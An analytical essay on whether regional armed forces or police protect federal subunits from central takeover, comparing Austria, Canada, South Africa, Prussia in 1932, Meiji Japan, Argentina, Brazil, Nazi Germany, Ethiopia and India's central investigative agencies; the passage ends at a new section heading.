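If the strong version is right, subunits without armed force will lose their authority. Austria has been a counterexample since 1945. Its nine Länder have no police forces of their own. The federal interior ministry commands more than 30,000 officers, and the only other police are small municipal forces in a few dozen towns. Länder district offices direct security matters in much of the country, but they do so under instructions from the federal ministry.

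Austria's Länder are weak compared with the members of other federations, and they raise very little of their own tax revenue. Still, they have elected parliaments and make laws on matters such as building, land use and nature conservation. Any constitutional amendment that reduces their powers needs a two-thirds majority in the federal chamber that represents them. Their governors also have great influence inside the national parties, which is the kind of protection Riker would have looked for. This division of authority has lasted eighty years, probably not by accident, although no Austrian government in that time has seriously tried to abolish it.

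South Africa has had more open conflict between levels of government. The provinces can monitor the national police service, which has roughly 180,000 employees, but cannot command it. Several large cities have their own police for traffic, by-laws and crime prevention. The provinces run most public schools and hospitals, but the national government provides well over nine-tenths of their money.

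The Western Cape has tested these arrangements, because the Democratic Alliance has governed it since 2009, while the African National Congress governed the country alone until 2024. In 2012 the province set up a commission of inquiry into poor policing in Khayelitsha, a large township in Cape Town. The national police minister went to court to stop it. In October 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled for the province, and the commission could summon police officers to testify. The province has since paid for more than a thousand additional law-enforcement officers employed by the City of Cape Town. The province has also asked, unsuccessfully, for control of the police.

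Other provinces have temporarily lost some of their powers. The constitution lets the national cabinet step in when a province fails to carry out its duties. In December 2011 the cabinet took over five departments of Limpopo's government, including its treasury, and later handed them back. The ANC governed both Limpopo and the country, so the cabinet was not targeting a province run by the opposition. But the takeover shows how limited a province's autonomy is when the centre can lawfully take over its offices. South Africa therefore counts against the strong version, but less than it would if its provinces had more power.

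Canada's provinces have much more, including control of health care, schools and natural resources, and they levy their own income taxes. Ontario and Quebec also have provincial police forces. The other eight provinces hire the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), a federal force, under contracts that run until 2032. They pay 70 per cent of the cost of provincial policing and set its priorities, while the force remains under federal management. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the RCMP shares the work with a provincial constabulary.

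Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia and Nova Scotia have essentially the same constitutional powers, though only the first two have their own provincial police forces. If such a force were essential to autonomy, British Columbia and Nova Scotia should have lost powers that Ontario and Quebec kept. Quebec has obtained some special arrangements, for example on immigration and pensions, but its language, politics and number of seats in parliament explain these better than its police force does.

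Relying on a federal police force has sometimes limited what a province could do. During a loggers' strike in 1959, Newfoundland asked for 50 more RCMP officers under its contract, and the federal government refused. The head of the RCMP resigned in protest. The province had lost control over how many police it could deploy, but it kept its legal powers. The contracts can also work in a province's favour. In 2022 Alberta's justice minister told the RCMP that confiscating newly banned guns was not a priority for the province, and objected to using provincially funded officers for it.

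A harder test came in the 1930s. Alberta had disbanded its provincial police in 1932 and hired the RCMP instead. From 1937 the federal government used a constitutional power called disallowance to strike down several of Alberta's laws on banking and credit. It did not strike down a repressive 1937 Quebec law that let the authorities padlock buildings used for communist propaganda. Quebec had its own police, but it also had far more votes in federal elections than Alberta. The federal government last used disallowance in 1943. Most of the provinces that benefited from its disuse had no provincial police force, or gave theirs up soon afterwards.

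A defender of the strong version could reply that the Canadian provinces have chosen to hire the RCMP and could build their own forces. Alberta has passed legislation for one, and Saskatchewan has started a small marshals service. All the larger provinces also have city police forces outside federal command. Canada therefore shows that a province can do without its own police for decades, but not that it could do so if it were unable to create them. Austria is the stronger counterexample because its Länder cannot create their own police.

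### Prussia, July 1932

Unlike these subunits, the German state of Prussia had a force of its own. Its police had roughly 90,000 members, while the national army had 100,000, the limit set by the Treaty of Versailles. Prussia also contained about three-fifths of Germany's population. A coalition led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun had governed it for most of the 1920s and had tried to make the police loyal to the republic.

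On 20 July 1932 the conservative Chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed Braun's government. He acted on an emergency decree from President Paul von Hindenburg that made him Reich Commissioner for Prussia. He justified the removal by citing the state's failure to keep order, after a Nazi march through Altona three days earlier had ended in fighting and 18 deaths. The army took charge of security in Berlin and the surrounding province, and soldiers arrested the three top Berlin police officials. Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, declared that he would yield only to force. He left his office that evening when Papen's new police chief arrived with two officers, and nobody fired a shot in Prussia's defence.

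The ministers had several reasons not to fight:

- **Strength.** The police had lighter weapons than the army, and many of their officers sympathised with the nationalist right. The Nazis' own paramilitary force, the SA, had more than 400,000 members and might have joined in against them.
- **No prospect of a strike.** A general strike had defeated a right-wing coup in 1920, but by 1932 more than five million Germans were registered as unemployed and could have replaced the strikers. The Communists regarded the Social Democrats as enemies.
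- **A weak mandate.** Braun's coalition had lost its majority in April, when it won 163 of 423 seats. It remained in office as a caretaker only because no other coalition could agree on a successor.
- **The law.** Article 48 of the constitution allowed the President to use the army against a state that failed in its duties. The ministers preferred to challenge his decision in court and wait for the national election on 31 July.

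Historians disagree about the decision. Karl Dietrich Bracher thought the ministers gave up too easily and demoralised the republic's supporters, whereas Heinrich August Winkler thought armed resistance would have ended in a bloody defeat. The fighting in Vienna, which was both a city and a Land, offers some support for Winkler. In February 1934 the Social Democrats' banned militia fought the Austrian army and police there and in other towns. It lost within days, more than 300 people died, and a federal commissioner took over the city. The comparison is imperfect because the militia belonged to a party and Vienna had no large police force on its side.

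Prussia took its case to the constitutional court in Leipzig, and Bavaria and Baden joined it because they feared the precedent. On 25 October 1932 the court found that Prussia had not failed in its duties, but that the President could temporarily transfer the ministers' powers to a commissioner to restore security. He could not remove the ministers from office, and they kept the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the national chamber for the states.

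Braun's ministers thus remained the lawful government of Prussia but had almost no power, because Papen's commissioners kept the police and the administration. When Hitler became Chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took control of the Prussian police, and a new decree in February stripped Braun's government of its remaining powers. The Nazis then abolished the self-government of all the Länder.

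Prussia's defeat fits the game quite closely. Prussia had force, but Article 48 left room for doubt about whether the President had broken the rules, and the court took three months to give a divided answer. Bavaria and Baden were willing to share the costs of a lawsuit but offered no other resistance. Police may also disobey orders, a weakness the game leaves out. Severing could not assume that his officers would fight the army for a government that had just lost an election.

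### Which version survives

These cases show that the strong version of the claim is not a general rule. Austria's Länder have kept their authority for eighty years without police, and most Canadian provinces have kept far more authority while hiring their police from the federal government. Prussia shows that even a large force may not be enough. Force may still matter if a central government sets out to destroy its subunits, since neither Canada nor Austria since 1945 has faced such an attempt.

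The broad version fits the evidence better, provided it counts a centre's need for civilian officials as well as police. In Austria, South Africa and Canada, a centre that dismissed the subunits' governments would still need people to run their hospitals, schools or district offices. But these countries also have independent courts and competitive parties, so the survival of their division of power does not show that the need for officials protected it.

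Prussia also shows a gap in the broad version. The Reich needed the Prussian administration and could not have replaced it in a day, but Papen removed only the ministers and some senior officials, and the rest of the staff carried on working for him. The centre's need for a subunit's administration protects the subunit only if its officials would refuse to serve a centre that had removed their government, or if the centre has no lawful way to take charge of them.

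## How central governments disarmed and absorbed regional powers

Papen took over Prussia's police and government in a single day. Central governments have usually needed longer to absorb a region with its own forces. Most have taken over the command, pay and appointments of the region's forces, and either merged those forces into their own or dissolved them. They have also replaced the region's leaders with people who answer to the centre, and made the change permanent by law.

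If regions tend to lose their autonomy only after losing their forces, the forces were probably protecting it, which supports the strong version of the claim. A region that loses its autonomy while still armed weakens the case for the strong version without refuting it. The most direct test is whether any region kept its authority after losing its forces.

### Japan, 1869 to 1877

In 1868 Japan was divided into more than 260 domains. It was not a federation, but the domains' hereditary lords, the daimyo, collected taxes and kept their own samurai. That year a coalition led by two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and formed a government in the name of the young Emperor Meiji. The new government confiscated the lands of the shogun and his loyal supporters, about a quarter of the country.

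In 1869 the new leaders persuaded the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū to hand their domains to the Emperor. Nearly all the other lords followed for fear of looking disloyal, and the court ordered the last 14 to comply. The lords became governors of their old domains and kept their troops and a tenth of the revenue, but the government now set the qualifications for their subordinates. It also took over paying the samurai's stipends, which weakened the samurai's ties to their lords.

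The government still had almost no army of its own. Early in 1871 the domains of Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa supplied it with a guard of 8,000 to 10,000 men. In August the government abolished the 261 remaining domains, replaced them with prefectures under appointed governors and made the former lords live in Tokyo. None of the lords fought. The government promised them generous stipends and took over their domains' debts, which relieved many of them. The northern domain of Morioka had dissolved itself in 1870 because it was insolvent.

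Afterwards, the government disbanded the domain armies, set up garrisons under central command and introduced conscription in 1873. In the former Satsuma domain, local samurai continued to run the administration and withheld its tax revenue from Tokyo. They rebelled in 1877, after the government tried to remove munitions stored there. About 30,000 rebels fought an army of roughly 60,000, many of them conscripts, and had lost by September.

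Most of the lords gave up their domains while they still had soldiers. The strongest domains had joined the centre, and the centre compensated the rest, much as it buys off West in the two-subunit game.

### Argentina, 1880

Buenos Aires was Argentina's richest province, and its capital city also housed the national government, which Governor Carlos Tejedor called the province's guest. In April 1880 Tejedor lost the presidential election to General Julio Roca by 70 electoral votes to 155. He refused to accept the result and prepared to fight, using the provincial militia, volunteer battalions and imported rifles. President Nicolás Avellaneda moved his government to the nearby town of Belgrano and brought in the national army.

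Roughly 20,000 men fought around the city in June, and perhaps 3,000 were killed or wounded. Of the other thirteen provinces, only Corrientes sided with Buenos Aires. Tejedor resigned soon after his defeat. Congress then dissolved the provincial legislature and made the city a federal district in September. In October, it banned all provinces from forming military units under any name.

Here the province was defeated before it lost authority, as the strong version would predict. But it kept its own constitution, elected government and courts, even though it lost its largest city. It founded a police force that December and a new capital, La Plata, in 1882. The other provinces also kept their governments, although the ban took away their right to raise troops.

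The provinces' autonomy was insecure. Article 6 of Argentina's constitution lets the federal government take over a province to restore republican government or repel an invasion. Presidents have used this power well over a hundred times, sometimes to remove opposition governors. They also used it before 1880, when the provinces still had militias, so disarmament cannot fully explain these interventions. Several military regimes between 1930 and 1983 appointed the provincial governors, but elected provincial governments returned each time.

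### Brazil, 1930 to 1937

Brazil's constitution of 1891 let the states organise military forces, and São Paulo's Public Force eventually had artillery and aircraft. The force hired French instructors in 1906, thirteen years before the national army did. In 1926 US military intelligence estimated that the states had 45,821 men under arms, over 14,000 of them in São Paulo. The federal army had about 39,000 men in 1925.

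These forces may have deterred the centre. In 1911 and 1912 President Hermes da Fonseca helped oust the ruling groups of several northern states, and federal forces shelled Salvador, the capital of Bahia. He left São Paulo alone, but its wealth and votes also protected it, so it is hard to tell how much its army contributed. In 1917 the federal government began bringing the state forces under its influence by making them auxiliaries of the army. If a governor refused, his men would become liable for conscription.

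In October 1930 state forces helped to overthrow Brazil's federal government. Minas Gerais, with about 5,000 poorly armed men, defeated the federal garrison on its territory, and the revolt brought Getúlio Vargas of Rio Grande do Sul to power. Vargas dissolved the state legislatures and replaced nearly all the governors with appointees called interventors. In 1931, after he had replaced the governors, he limited what states could spend on their forces and banned them from having artillery or aircraft.

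São Paulo rebelled in July 1932 and demanded a constitution. It raised about 40,000 men, including police, army defectors and volunteers, and had about ten aircraft. Vargas had about 100,000 men and 58 aircraft, and police from 18 other states fought on his side. São Paulo surrendered in October. Its revolt may have hastened the constitution of 1934, which restored elected state governments, but two months before the fighting began, Vargas had set a date for electing a constitutional assembly.

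Vargas followed a different sequence in 1937, taking over a state's force before he imposed central rule. The governor of Rio Grande do Sul, José Antônio Flores da Cunha, had become a powerful opponent with a large force of his own. In October the federal government took command of the state's Military Brigade, and Flores da Cunha fled to Uruguay. On 10 November Vargas closed Congress and established a dictatorship, the Estado Novo ("New State"). He put interventors in charge of the states again and held a ceremony to burn their flags.

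Elected governors returned after Vargas fell in 1945, and again in the 1980s towards the end of a 21-year military dictatorship. Brazil's 1988 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the federation. Governors now command military police forces that had 385,883 members in 2020, about as many as the armed forces have on active duty. The military police are also an army reserve and have no heavy weapons.

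A crisis in 1961 showed how much the balance had shifted. Military ministers tried to stop Vice-President João Goulart from taking over the presidency, and the governor of Rio Grande do Sul prepared to resist them. His brigade had only light weapons to use against tanks and aircraft. Goulart took office with reduced powers, but the governor owed much of his success to the regional army commander, who had changed sides.

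### Germany, 1933 and 1934

In early 1933, Göring reinforced Prussia's police, which the Reich already controlled, with about 50,000 auxiliaries, mostly from the SA and other paramilitary groups. A decree issued after the Reichstag fire in February let the Reich temporarily take over the powers of any Land that failed to restore order.

Between 5 and 9 March Wilhelm Frick, the Reich interior minister, used this decree to install commissioners in the Länder that the Nazis did not already govern. He justified this by citing disorder that SA men had often created. Bavaria was the last state taken over. Its premier, Heinrich Held, at first refused to accept a commissioner and looked to the army for help, but the army did not intervene, and the Nazis took control of Munich on the night of 9 March.

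The legal changes followed in stages:

- **31 March 1933.** A law dissolved every Land parliament except Prussia's and redistributed the seats according to the latest national election results.
- **7 April 1933.** A second law placed Reich governors over the Länder.
- **30 January 1934.** The Law on the Reconstruction of the Reich abolished the Land parliaments and transferred the Länder's sovereignty to the Reich.
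- **14 February 1934.** Hitler's cabinet abolished the Reichsrat.

The police were the last to merge. The army absorbed their militarised units, about 56,000 men, in 1935, and Heinrich Himmler became head of a single national police force in 1936. The Länder had lost command of their police more than three years earlier, when they lost their governments. The Nazis did not need to disband the police, because most officers stayed on under new superiors.

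### Ethiopia since 2023

Ethiopia's 1995 constitution created regional states, drawn largely along ethnic lines, and let each run its own police. From 2007 the regions also built up paramilitary "special forces". The federal government set up the first one, in the Somali region, to fight separatists. That force answered mainly to the regional president and grew to about 40,000 men.

In April 2023 the federal government ordered the regions to dissolve these forces and offered their members places in the army or the police. Resistance was strongest in Amhara, a region of more than 20 million people. Amhara's special forces and a militia movement called Fano had fought beside the federal army in the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022 and seized land that Tigray also claimed. Protests broke out within days, and some members of the special forces joined Fano. After heavy fighting in August, the regional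 government asked for federal troops.

The insurgency had causes besides the order. CGRS's *Veiligheidssituatie in Amhara* (2026), a report by Belgium's asylum authority, also lists the November 2022 peace deal with Tigray, which the government made without Amhara, and the low legitimacy of both the federal and regional authorities. UCDP's *Ethiopia*, from a conflict-data programme at Uppsala University, traces much of the breakdown in relations to the same deal. ACLED's *The TPLF's move to fully control Tigray*, an analysis by a conflict-monitoring group, also describes relations souring after the deal but attributes the start of direct fighting to the dissolution of the forces.

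The resistance in Amhara included former regional soldiers, who fought against their regional government as well as the federal one. A branch of the national ruling party, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed's Prosperity Party, had governed Amhara since 2019, so the centre had political allies in charge before it tried to disarm the region. Madison had assumed that a militia would fight under a state government it trusted.

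The order did not bring Amhara under firm federal control. According to CGRS, the army and the authorities hold the main towns while Fano groups dominate the countryside. ACLED recorded 5,129 deaths in the region between March 2025 and March 2026, at least 575 of them civilians. On 29 November 2026, a drone hit an army base in Bahir Dar, the regional capital, and a group linked to Fano claimed responsibility (Arab News, *Drone strike hits Ethiopian army base in northern Amhara*, 2026).

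Ethiopia has not fully disarmed its regions either. Amhara now has an "anti-riot force" that fights on the government's side. In another region, Benishangul-Gumuz, residents told the news outlet Addis Standard that attackers killed about 45 members of the region's security forces in early November 2026. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026), which carries the report, lists anti-riot police, militias and special forces among the targets.

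Tigray kept much heavier weapons. The 2022 peace deal required its forces to disarm, but they still had tanks and artillery in September 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *War has returned to Ethiopia's Tigray* (2026). That May, the region's dominant party, the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), reinstated the regional government that held office before the 2022 deal. Tigrayan forces seized three federally controlled airports in September, and each side accused the other of attacking first. Federal and allied forces entered the regional capital, Mekelle, on 4 October, according to The Irish Times' *Ethiopian government forces claim control of Tigray's capital* (2026).

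Tigray lost control of its capital despite having an army, whereas the attempt to disarm Amhara helped to start a rebellion that has lasted more than three years. Amhara resisted partly because the federal government asked it to give up its forces while Tigray, which claimed some of the same land, still had an army. Some Fano groups have since aligned themselves with the TPLF, their former enemy, against the federal government.

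### The harm done by regional armies

Regional armies have brought great suffering to the people they were supposed to protect. Researchers at Ghent University estimated that 500,000 civilians died from violence, famine and the collapse of health services in the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022, according to Naharnet's *Renewed fighting in north Ethiopia shatters peace deal that ended 2022 war* (2026). The federal army and its Eritrean allies share responsibility for those deaths, but a war on that scale would have been much less likely if Tigray had had no army. Argentina's provinces fought one another and the national government on and off from 1814 to 1880.

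Regional forces have also kept local despots in power. In Ethiopia's Somali region, the special police tortured and killed opponents of the regional president, Abdi Iley, until the federal army removed him in 2018. Brazil's Public Forces protected the small groups of families and landowners who dominated state politics. A regional force may also attack its own government. In 2019 Amhara's security chief, Asaminew Tsige, tried to seize power in the region, and his men killed its president.

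Federations might still need regional armies despite these harms, but the harms affect whether disarming a region should count as a loss. When the federal army removed Abdi Iley, it reduced the region's autonomy and also freed its residents from a violent ruler.

### What the strong version can still explain

The centre disarmed the region first in only some of these cases:

| Case | What came first | What followed |
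|---|---|---|
| Japan | Lords gave up legal title in 1869 and their domains in 1871 | Government disbanded the domain armies |
| Buenos Aires | Military defeat in June 1880 | Loss of the city and a ban on provincial troops |
| Brazil, 1930–32 | Vargas replaced governors | Limits on state weapons, then São Paulo's defeat |
| Brazil, 1937 | Federal command of Rio Grande do Sul's brigade | Dictatorship and appointed state rulers |
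| German Länder | Nazis took over governments and police together in 1933 | Loss of sovereignty in 1934 and a national police force in 1936 |
| Amhara | National ruling party governed the region from 2019 | Order to dissolve the special forces in 2023 |

Brazil in 1937 best fits the strong version of the claim that federal safeguards depend on regional forces, because Vargas dealt with the governor who had the most troops just before he abolished the states' autonomy. Elsewhere, the centre often won over or replaced a region's leaders while the region's forces were still intact. Those forces then offered little protection because their commanders worked for the centre.

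The later history of Argentina and Brazil is harder to explain under the strong version. Both countries took away their regions' ability to fight the national army, yet both are federations today. Their regions still have large police forces, which might slow a takeover, but that supports only the weaker reading of "resist", and Austria's Länder have kept their authority without any police of their own.

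Their later history also suggests that national elections mattered more than regional armies. In both countries the regions lost their elected governments under dictatorships and regained them when national elections returned, without rebuilding their armies. Regional force could still affect when a determined ruler acted and which region he targeted, as it may have done for São Paulo in 1912, but dividing power between central and regional governments has not generally required it.

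## India's central forces and investigators in the states

India's 28 states command about 2.1 million police officers, and several of their forces have around 100,000 members or more. If police can protect a regional government from the centre, the effect should be easier to see in India than in Austria or South Africa. The centre has left these forces in place, but it has added its own police and investigators, who can work inside a state without help from the state's officers. The constitution also lets the centre temporarily take over a state's government.

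### Taking over a state government

India's 1950 constitution assigns public order and police to the states. Article 355 obliges the centre to protect each state against external aggression and internal disturbance, and to ensure that its government follows the constitution. Under Article 356, the President can impose President's Rule when satisfied, from the state governor's report or otherwise, that a state can no longer be governed constitutionally. The state's ministers then lose office, the governor runs the administration and Parliament takes over the powers of the state legislature. Both houses must approve President's Rule within two months.

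In practice the prime minister's cabinet decides, because the President acts on its advice and the centre appoints the governors. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, hoped the article would remain a "dead letter", but the centre used it about 100 times between 1950 and 1994. Sometimes it did so because no party could form a government, but at other times it removed rival governments that could have carried on. The Janata Party dismissed nine Congress-run state governments in 1977, and Congress dismissed nine state governments after it returned to power in 1980.

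The dismissed governments did not order their police to resist. Senior officers belong to the Indian Police Service. The centre recruits its members and assigns them to the states, and only the centre can dismiss them. Under President's Rule, the governor also has lawful command of the state police. Papen had the same advantage in Prussia in 1932, when most of the staff kept working under his commissioners.

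S. R. Bommai of Karnataka, one of the dismissed chief ministers, lost office in 1989 without a chance to prove his majority. In *S.R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994), nine Supreme Court judges held that courts can review President's Rule and reinstate a government. They also held that a vote in the state assembly should normally decide whether a chief minister has a majority, and that the centre may not dissolve the assembly before Parliament approves. The court found the Karnataka dismissal unlawful. Because it considered secularism part of the constitution's basic structure, it upheld the dismissal of three Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) state governments that the centre had removed after a Hindu crowd demolished the Babri mosque in 1992.

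The centre imposed President's Rule about 29 times between 1995 and 2021, or roughly 1.1 times a year, down from roughly 2.2 earlier. In 2016 the Supreme Court restored a dismissed government in Arunachal Pradesh. *Bommai* was probably not the only cause of the decline, because no party won a national majority between 1989 and 2014 and prime ministers needed regional parties as allies. In 1999 the centre gave up President's Rule in Bihar within a month because it lacked the votes in the upper house.

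### Working around the state police

The centre's other instruments leave the state government in office. They differ in how much they still need from it:

| Central body | Main work | What it needs from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Central armed police forces | Guard duty, riots, insurgencies, elections | Usually a request, though not for elections |
| Border Security Force | Border patrols, searches and arrests | State police must take over the suspects |
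| National Investigation Agency (NIA) | Terrorism and related crimes | No consent |
| Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) | Corruption and other serious crimes | Consent, unless a court orders the investigation |
| Enforcement Directorate (ED) | Money laundering | No consent, but another agency must have recorded an underlying crime |

The central armed police forces have about a million posts. Lawyers disagree about whether the centre may send them into a state that objects. A 1976 amendment added an article that expressly allowed the centre to deploy them under its own command. Parliament repealed the article two years later but left deployment on the centre's list of legislative subjects.

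These forces play their largest role in elections. The national Election Commission deployed 2,407 companies, or about 240,000 officers, for West Bengal's 2026 election, up from 725 companies in 2021, according to Asianet Newsable's *BJP's Historic 2026 Win in West Bengal Ends Mamata's 15-Year Reign*. The 2026 deployment was about twice the size of the state's own police. Scroll's *Bengal election results* reports that the commission also had more than 1,500 people arrested as a precaution, although the Calcutta High Court had stayed earlier directives for such arrests.

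Prime Minister Narendra Modi's BJP won 206 of the 294 seats, according to the broadcaster DW, and ended 15 years of rule by Mamata Banerjee's Trinamool Congress. BJP leaders said the central police had let people vote without intimidation. Banerjee alleged that her opponents had misused those forces, Nagaland Tribune's *BJP storms Bengal, ends Mamata era in historic power shift* reports. The deployment's effect is hard to isolate, partly because the commission had also removed more than six million names from the voter roll.

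In 2021 the home ministry allowed the Border Security Force to search and arrest people within 50 kilometres of the border in Punjab, West Bengal and Assam, up from 15. Punjab challenged the change in the Supreme Court. The change has limited practical effect because the force cannot prosecute anyone itself.

Parliament created the National Investigation Agency (NIA) after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. When the centre assigns it a case, the state police must stop their investigation and hand over their files. In January 2020 a new Maharashtra government opposed to the BJP began reviewing a police case against left-wing activists over violence at Bhima Koregaon. Within days, the centre gave the case to the NIA.

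States have more control over the CBI, because the 1946 law behind it requires their consent. Most used to give this in advance for whole classes of cases, but by late 2024 eight states had withdrawn it, most of them run by opponents of the BJP. Maharashtra and Rajasthan had also withdrawn it but restored it after the BJP or its allies took office. However, the Supreme Court held in 2010 that the higher courts can order a CBI investigation without the state's consent. In October 2026 a High Court used this power in Punjab, which had withdrawn consent in 2020. It told the CBI to open a case on the ED's allegations of cash for official transfers involving the chief minister's office, according to Bajwa (2026), in *Punjab HC hands over ED's 'cash-for-transfers' probe against CM Mann's office*.

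The Enforcement Directorate belongs to the finance ministry and can search, seize property and make arrests throughout the country without a state's permission. It often brings central armed police to guard its searches, so it does not need the state's protection.

### Whom the agencies investigate

In September 2022 the *Indian Express* newspaper counted the prominent politicians whom the CBI and ED had charged, arrested, raided or questioned, using court records and official statements. It compared the Modi government with the Congress-led governments before it:

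| | Opposition politicians, 2004–2014 | Opposition politicians, 2014–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CBI | 43 of 72 (60%) | 118 of 124 (95%) |
| ED | 14 of 26 (54%) | 115 of 121 (95%) |

The newspaper had to judge who counted as prominent, and its figures don't show who was guilty. Even if opposition politicians had committed more crimes, that would not easily explain so large a change between the two periods. In April 2024 the newspaper examined the cases of 25 opposition politicians who had joined the BJP or its allies while under investigation for corruption. It found that agencies had closed three of the cases and that 20 more had stalled.

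The government replies that the agencies follow evidence and that politicians are a small part of their work. The ED reported in early 2023 that 176 of its 5,906 cases, about 3 per cent, involved current or former legislators. This does not address the complaint about selection, because the figure is not broken down by party.

The finance ministry told Parliament in March 2025 that the ED had opened 193 cases against politicians over about ten years and had won two convictions. The ED reports a conviction rate above 90 per cent, but it counts only completed trials, and most of its cases have not reached that stage. The accused can spend a long time in jail before a trial ends, because the money-laundering law normally allows bail only if the judge has reason to think the person is not guilty. V. Senthil Balaji, a minister in Tamil Nadu, spent 15 months in jail after the ED arrested him in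 June 2023. Tamil Nadu withdrew its consent to the CBI on the day of the arrest, but this did not stop the ED.

### The liquor company in Tamil Nadu

In March 2025 the ED searched the headquarters of the Tamil Nadu State Marketing Corporation (TASMAC), the state-owned company that sells liquor. The Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), a regional party opposed to Modi, then governed the state. The ED alleged kickbacks and manipulated contracts. For the underlying crimes, it relied on cases that the state's own anti-corruption police had opened earlier against individuals.

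The Madras High Court ruled against TASMAC in April. On 22 May the Supreme Court of India, in *Tamil Nadu State Marketing Corporation Limited (TASMAC) versus Directorate of Enforcement* (2025), stayed the proceedings against the company and barred the ED from further searches, seizures or investigation of it or its employees over the March events. Chief Justice B. R. Gavai told the government's lawyer that the ED was "crossing all the limits", according to The Week's *Liquor shop licences row SC says ED crossing all limits* (2025).

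The court extended the stay in October, pending a review of its 2022 judgment upholding the ED's powers. The Wire's *Supreme Court Questions ED's Probe Into Tamil Nadu Liquor Scam* reports that Gavai asked whether the local police could not look into the matter. The ED's lawyer replied that the agency was investigating only the money laundering and had found incriminating material. Tamil Nadu's police thus helped the state's case by serving as evidence that the centre did not need to step in, just as civilian police helped California, Oregon and Illinois in 2025.

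The protection was narrow. Shrivastava (2026), in *Supreme Court Dismisses Tamil Nadu Businessman's Challenge To ED Search*, reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a private businessman's challenge to an ED search of his home in the same investigation.

By July 2026 the DMK had lost power, and the state's anti-corruption police had opened a TASMAC case against Senthil Balaji. He complained that it copied the ED's Supreme Court affidavit word for word, according to The New Indian Express' *SC to hear plea for pre-arrest bail plea* (2026). The stay on the ED's investigation had kept the agency away from the company, but it could not stop the state police, now under a new government, from using the ED's findings. Jain's *Supreme Court Stays Senthil Balaji's Arrest In TASMAC Corruption Case* (2026) reports that the court stayed his arrest on 31 July and told him to cooperate. In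 August the state, which a year earlier had asked the Supreme Court to halt the ED's investigation, appealed against a High Court stay of its own investigation, according to Daily Thanthi's *டாஸ்மாக் முறைகேடு வழக்கு*.

### The Kolkata raid

West Bengal's government used its police more directly. On 8 January 2026 the ED was searching the Kolkata office of I-PAC, a political consultancy that worked for Trinamool, and the home of its co-founder over money from an alleged coal-smuggling scheme. Banerjee, then chief minister, arrived with senior police officers. The ED says they forcibly removed documents and devices, while Banerjee says she collected only her party's confidential material (Choudhury, *Supreme Court reserves verdict on ED's Article 32 plea for CBI probe*).

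State police then opened cases against the ED's officers. The ED turned to the Calcutta High Court, but a commotion in the courtroom prevented the hearing, so it went to the Supreme Court. On 15 January the judges stayed the police cases and ordered that security-camera footage be preserved.

Banerjee lost the election in May. In August the court said it intended to transfer the investigation of the alleged obstruction (Bakshi 2026, *Supreme Court Mulls CBI Probe Against Mamata Banerjee Over Alleged Obstruction*). On 29 October it reserved its decision on whether to send the case to the CBI or let the new state government decide. Banerjee's lawyer argued that the state could now refer the case to the CBI itself. The ED's lawyer objected that such a referral could lead to allegations of bad faith or collusion (IANS 2026, *I-PAC raid row*).

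The change of government also gave the ED a new source of cases. West Bengal's police recorded a complaint about Trinamool's finances, which the ED used as the basis for freezing three party accounts holding 4.4 billion rupees (about 50 million dollars). In August the Supreme Court refused to intervene, noting that the High Court's interim arrangements protected both sides, according to The Pioneer's *SC refuses relief to Mamata-led TMC faction over ED freeze* (2026). On 1 October it again refused Banerjee's faction access to frozen accounts and asked the High Court to speed up the case, according to Outlook India's *No Relief For Mamata Banerjee* (2026).

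### State police against central officers

Kolkata's police had confronted central investigators before. In February 2019 they briefly detained CBI officers who had come to question the city's police commissioner, Rajeev Kumar, about a collapsed investment scheme. The Supreme Court ordered Kumar to submit to questioning in another state but barred his arrest. By January 2026 he headed West Bengal's police, and the ED has asked for a case against him over the I-PAC raid.

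Some arrests of central officers were based on ordinary criminal allegations. In December 2023 Tamil Nadu's anti-corruption police arrested an ED officer, Ankit Tiwari, saying they had caught him taking a bribe. The Supreme Court stayed the case the next month. *SC hints probe against ED officer may be shifted to central agency* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the court refused to lift the stay and suggested that a central agency other than the ED might investigate. The judges were worried that a state in open conflict with the ED might not investigate its officer fairly. Central agencies might likewise not investigate opposition ministers fairly.

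### What the police forces protected

In January 2024, Jharkhand's police opened a case against ED officers after Chief Minister Hemant Soren filed a complaint. The ED arrested him anyway, just after he resigned. The High Court granted him bail in June, he returned to office in July, and voters re-elected his coalition in November. His police could not prevent the arrest, and his political recovery depended on a court and an election.

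The West Bengal police may have helped Banerjee keep material from the ED for some months, but they did not stop the investigation. In both West Bengal and Tamil Nadu, the police began investigating former ministers after the government changed. The police had protected particular politicians while those politicians commanded them, rather than protecting the state's authority. Indian courts accept that either side may abuse its power over the police. In July 2026, the Supreme Court rejected Tamil Nadu's appeal over another former DMK minister and remarked that the DMK may have acted similarly in office (Choudhury, *Supreme Court rejects TN plea challenging relief to former DMK minister*).

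The record of Article 356 also counts against the strong version of the claim. President's Rule became rarer after 1994 even though the central police forces grew. Court review and coalition politics explain the decline better than any change in the states' own strength. Courts have also continued to limit the ED. In October 2026 the Supreme Court stayed an investigation of Kerala's former chief minister for a week and warned the ED against intruding on other agencies' work (Roy, *Supreme Court stays probe against Pinarayi Vijayan for a week*). In November it required a member with legal training to decide whether the ED may keep attached property (Hindustan Times, *Judicial member must for ED attachment cases*, 2026).

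India gives the broad version some support, because the ED still needs another agency to record the underlying crime. A state can make it harder for the ED to start if its police decline to record the crime and it has withdrawn consent from the CBI. Courts can remove this obstacle too. On 2 November 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order to open a corruption case against K. N. Nehru, another former Tamil Nadu minister, using material from the ED (Bakshi 2026, *Supreme Court Dismisses Ex- TN Minister KN Nehru's Plea Against HC Direction*).

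## Why strong regional administrations made federations possible

India's central government can send its own police and investigators into the states, but a newly founded national government has neither. Its founders must build an administration or use the existing regional ones. Ziblatt (2004), in *Rethinking The Origins of Federalism*, argues that founders can rely only on regional governments that already work well, and that this is why Germany became a federation and Italy did not.

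### Prussia and Piedmont

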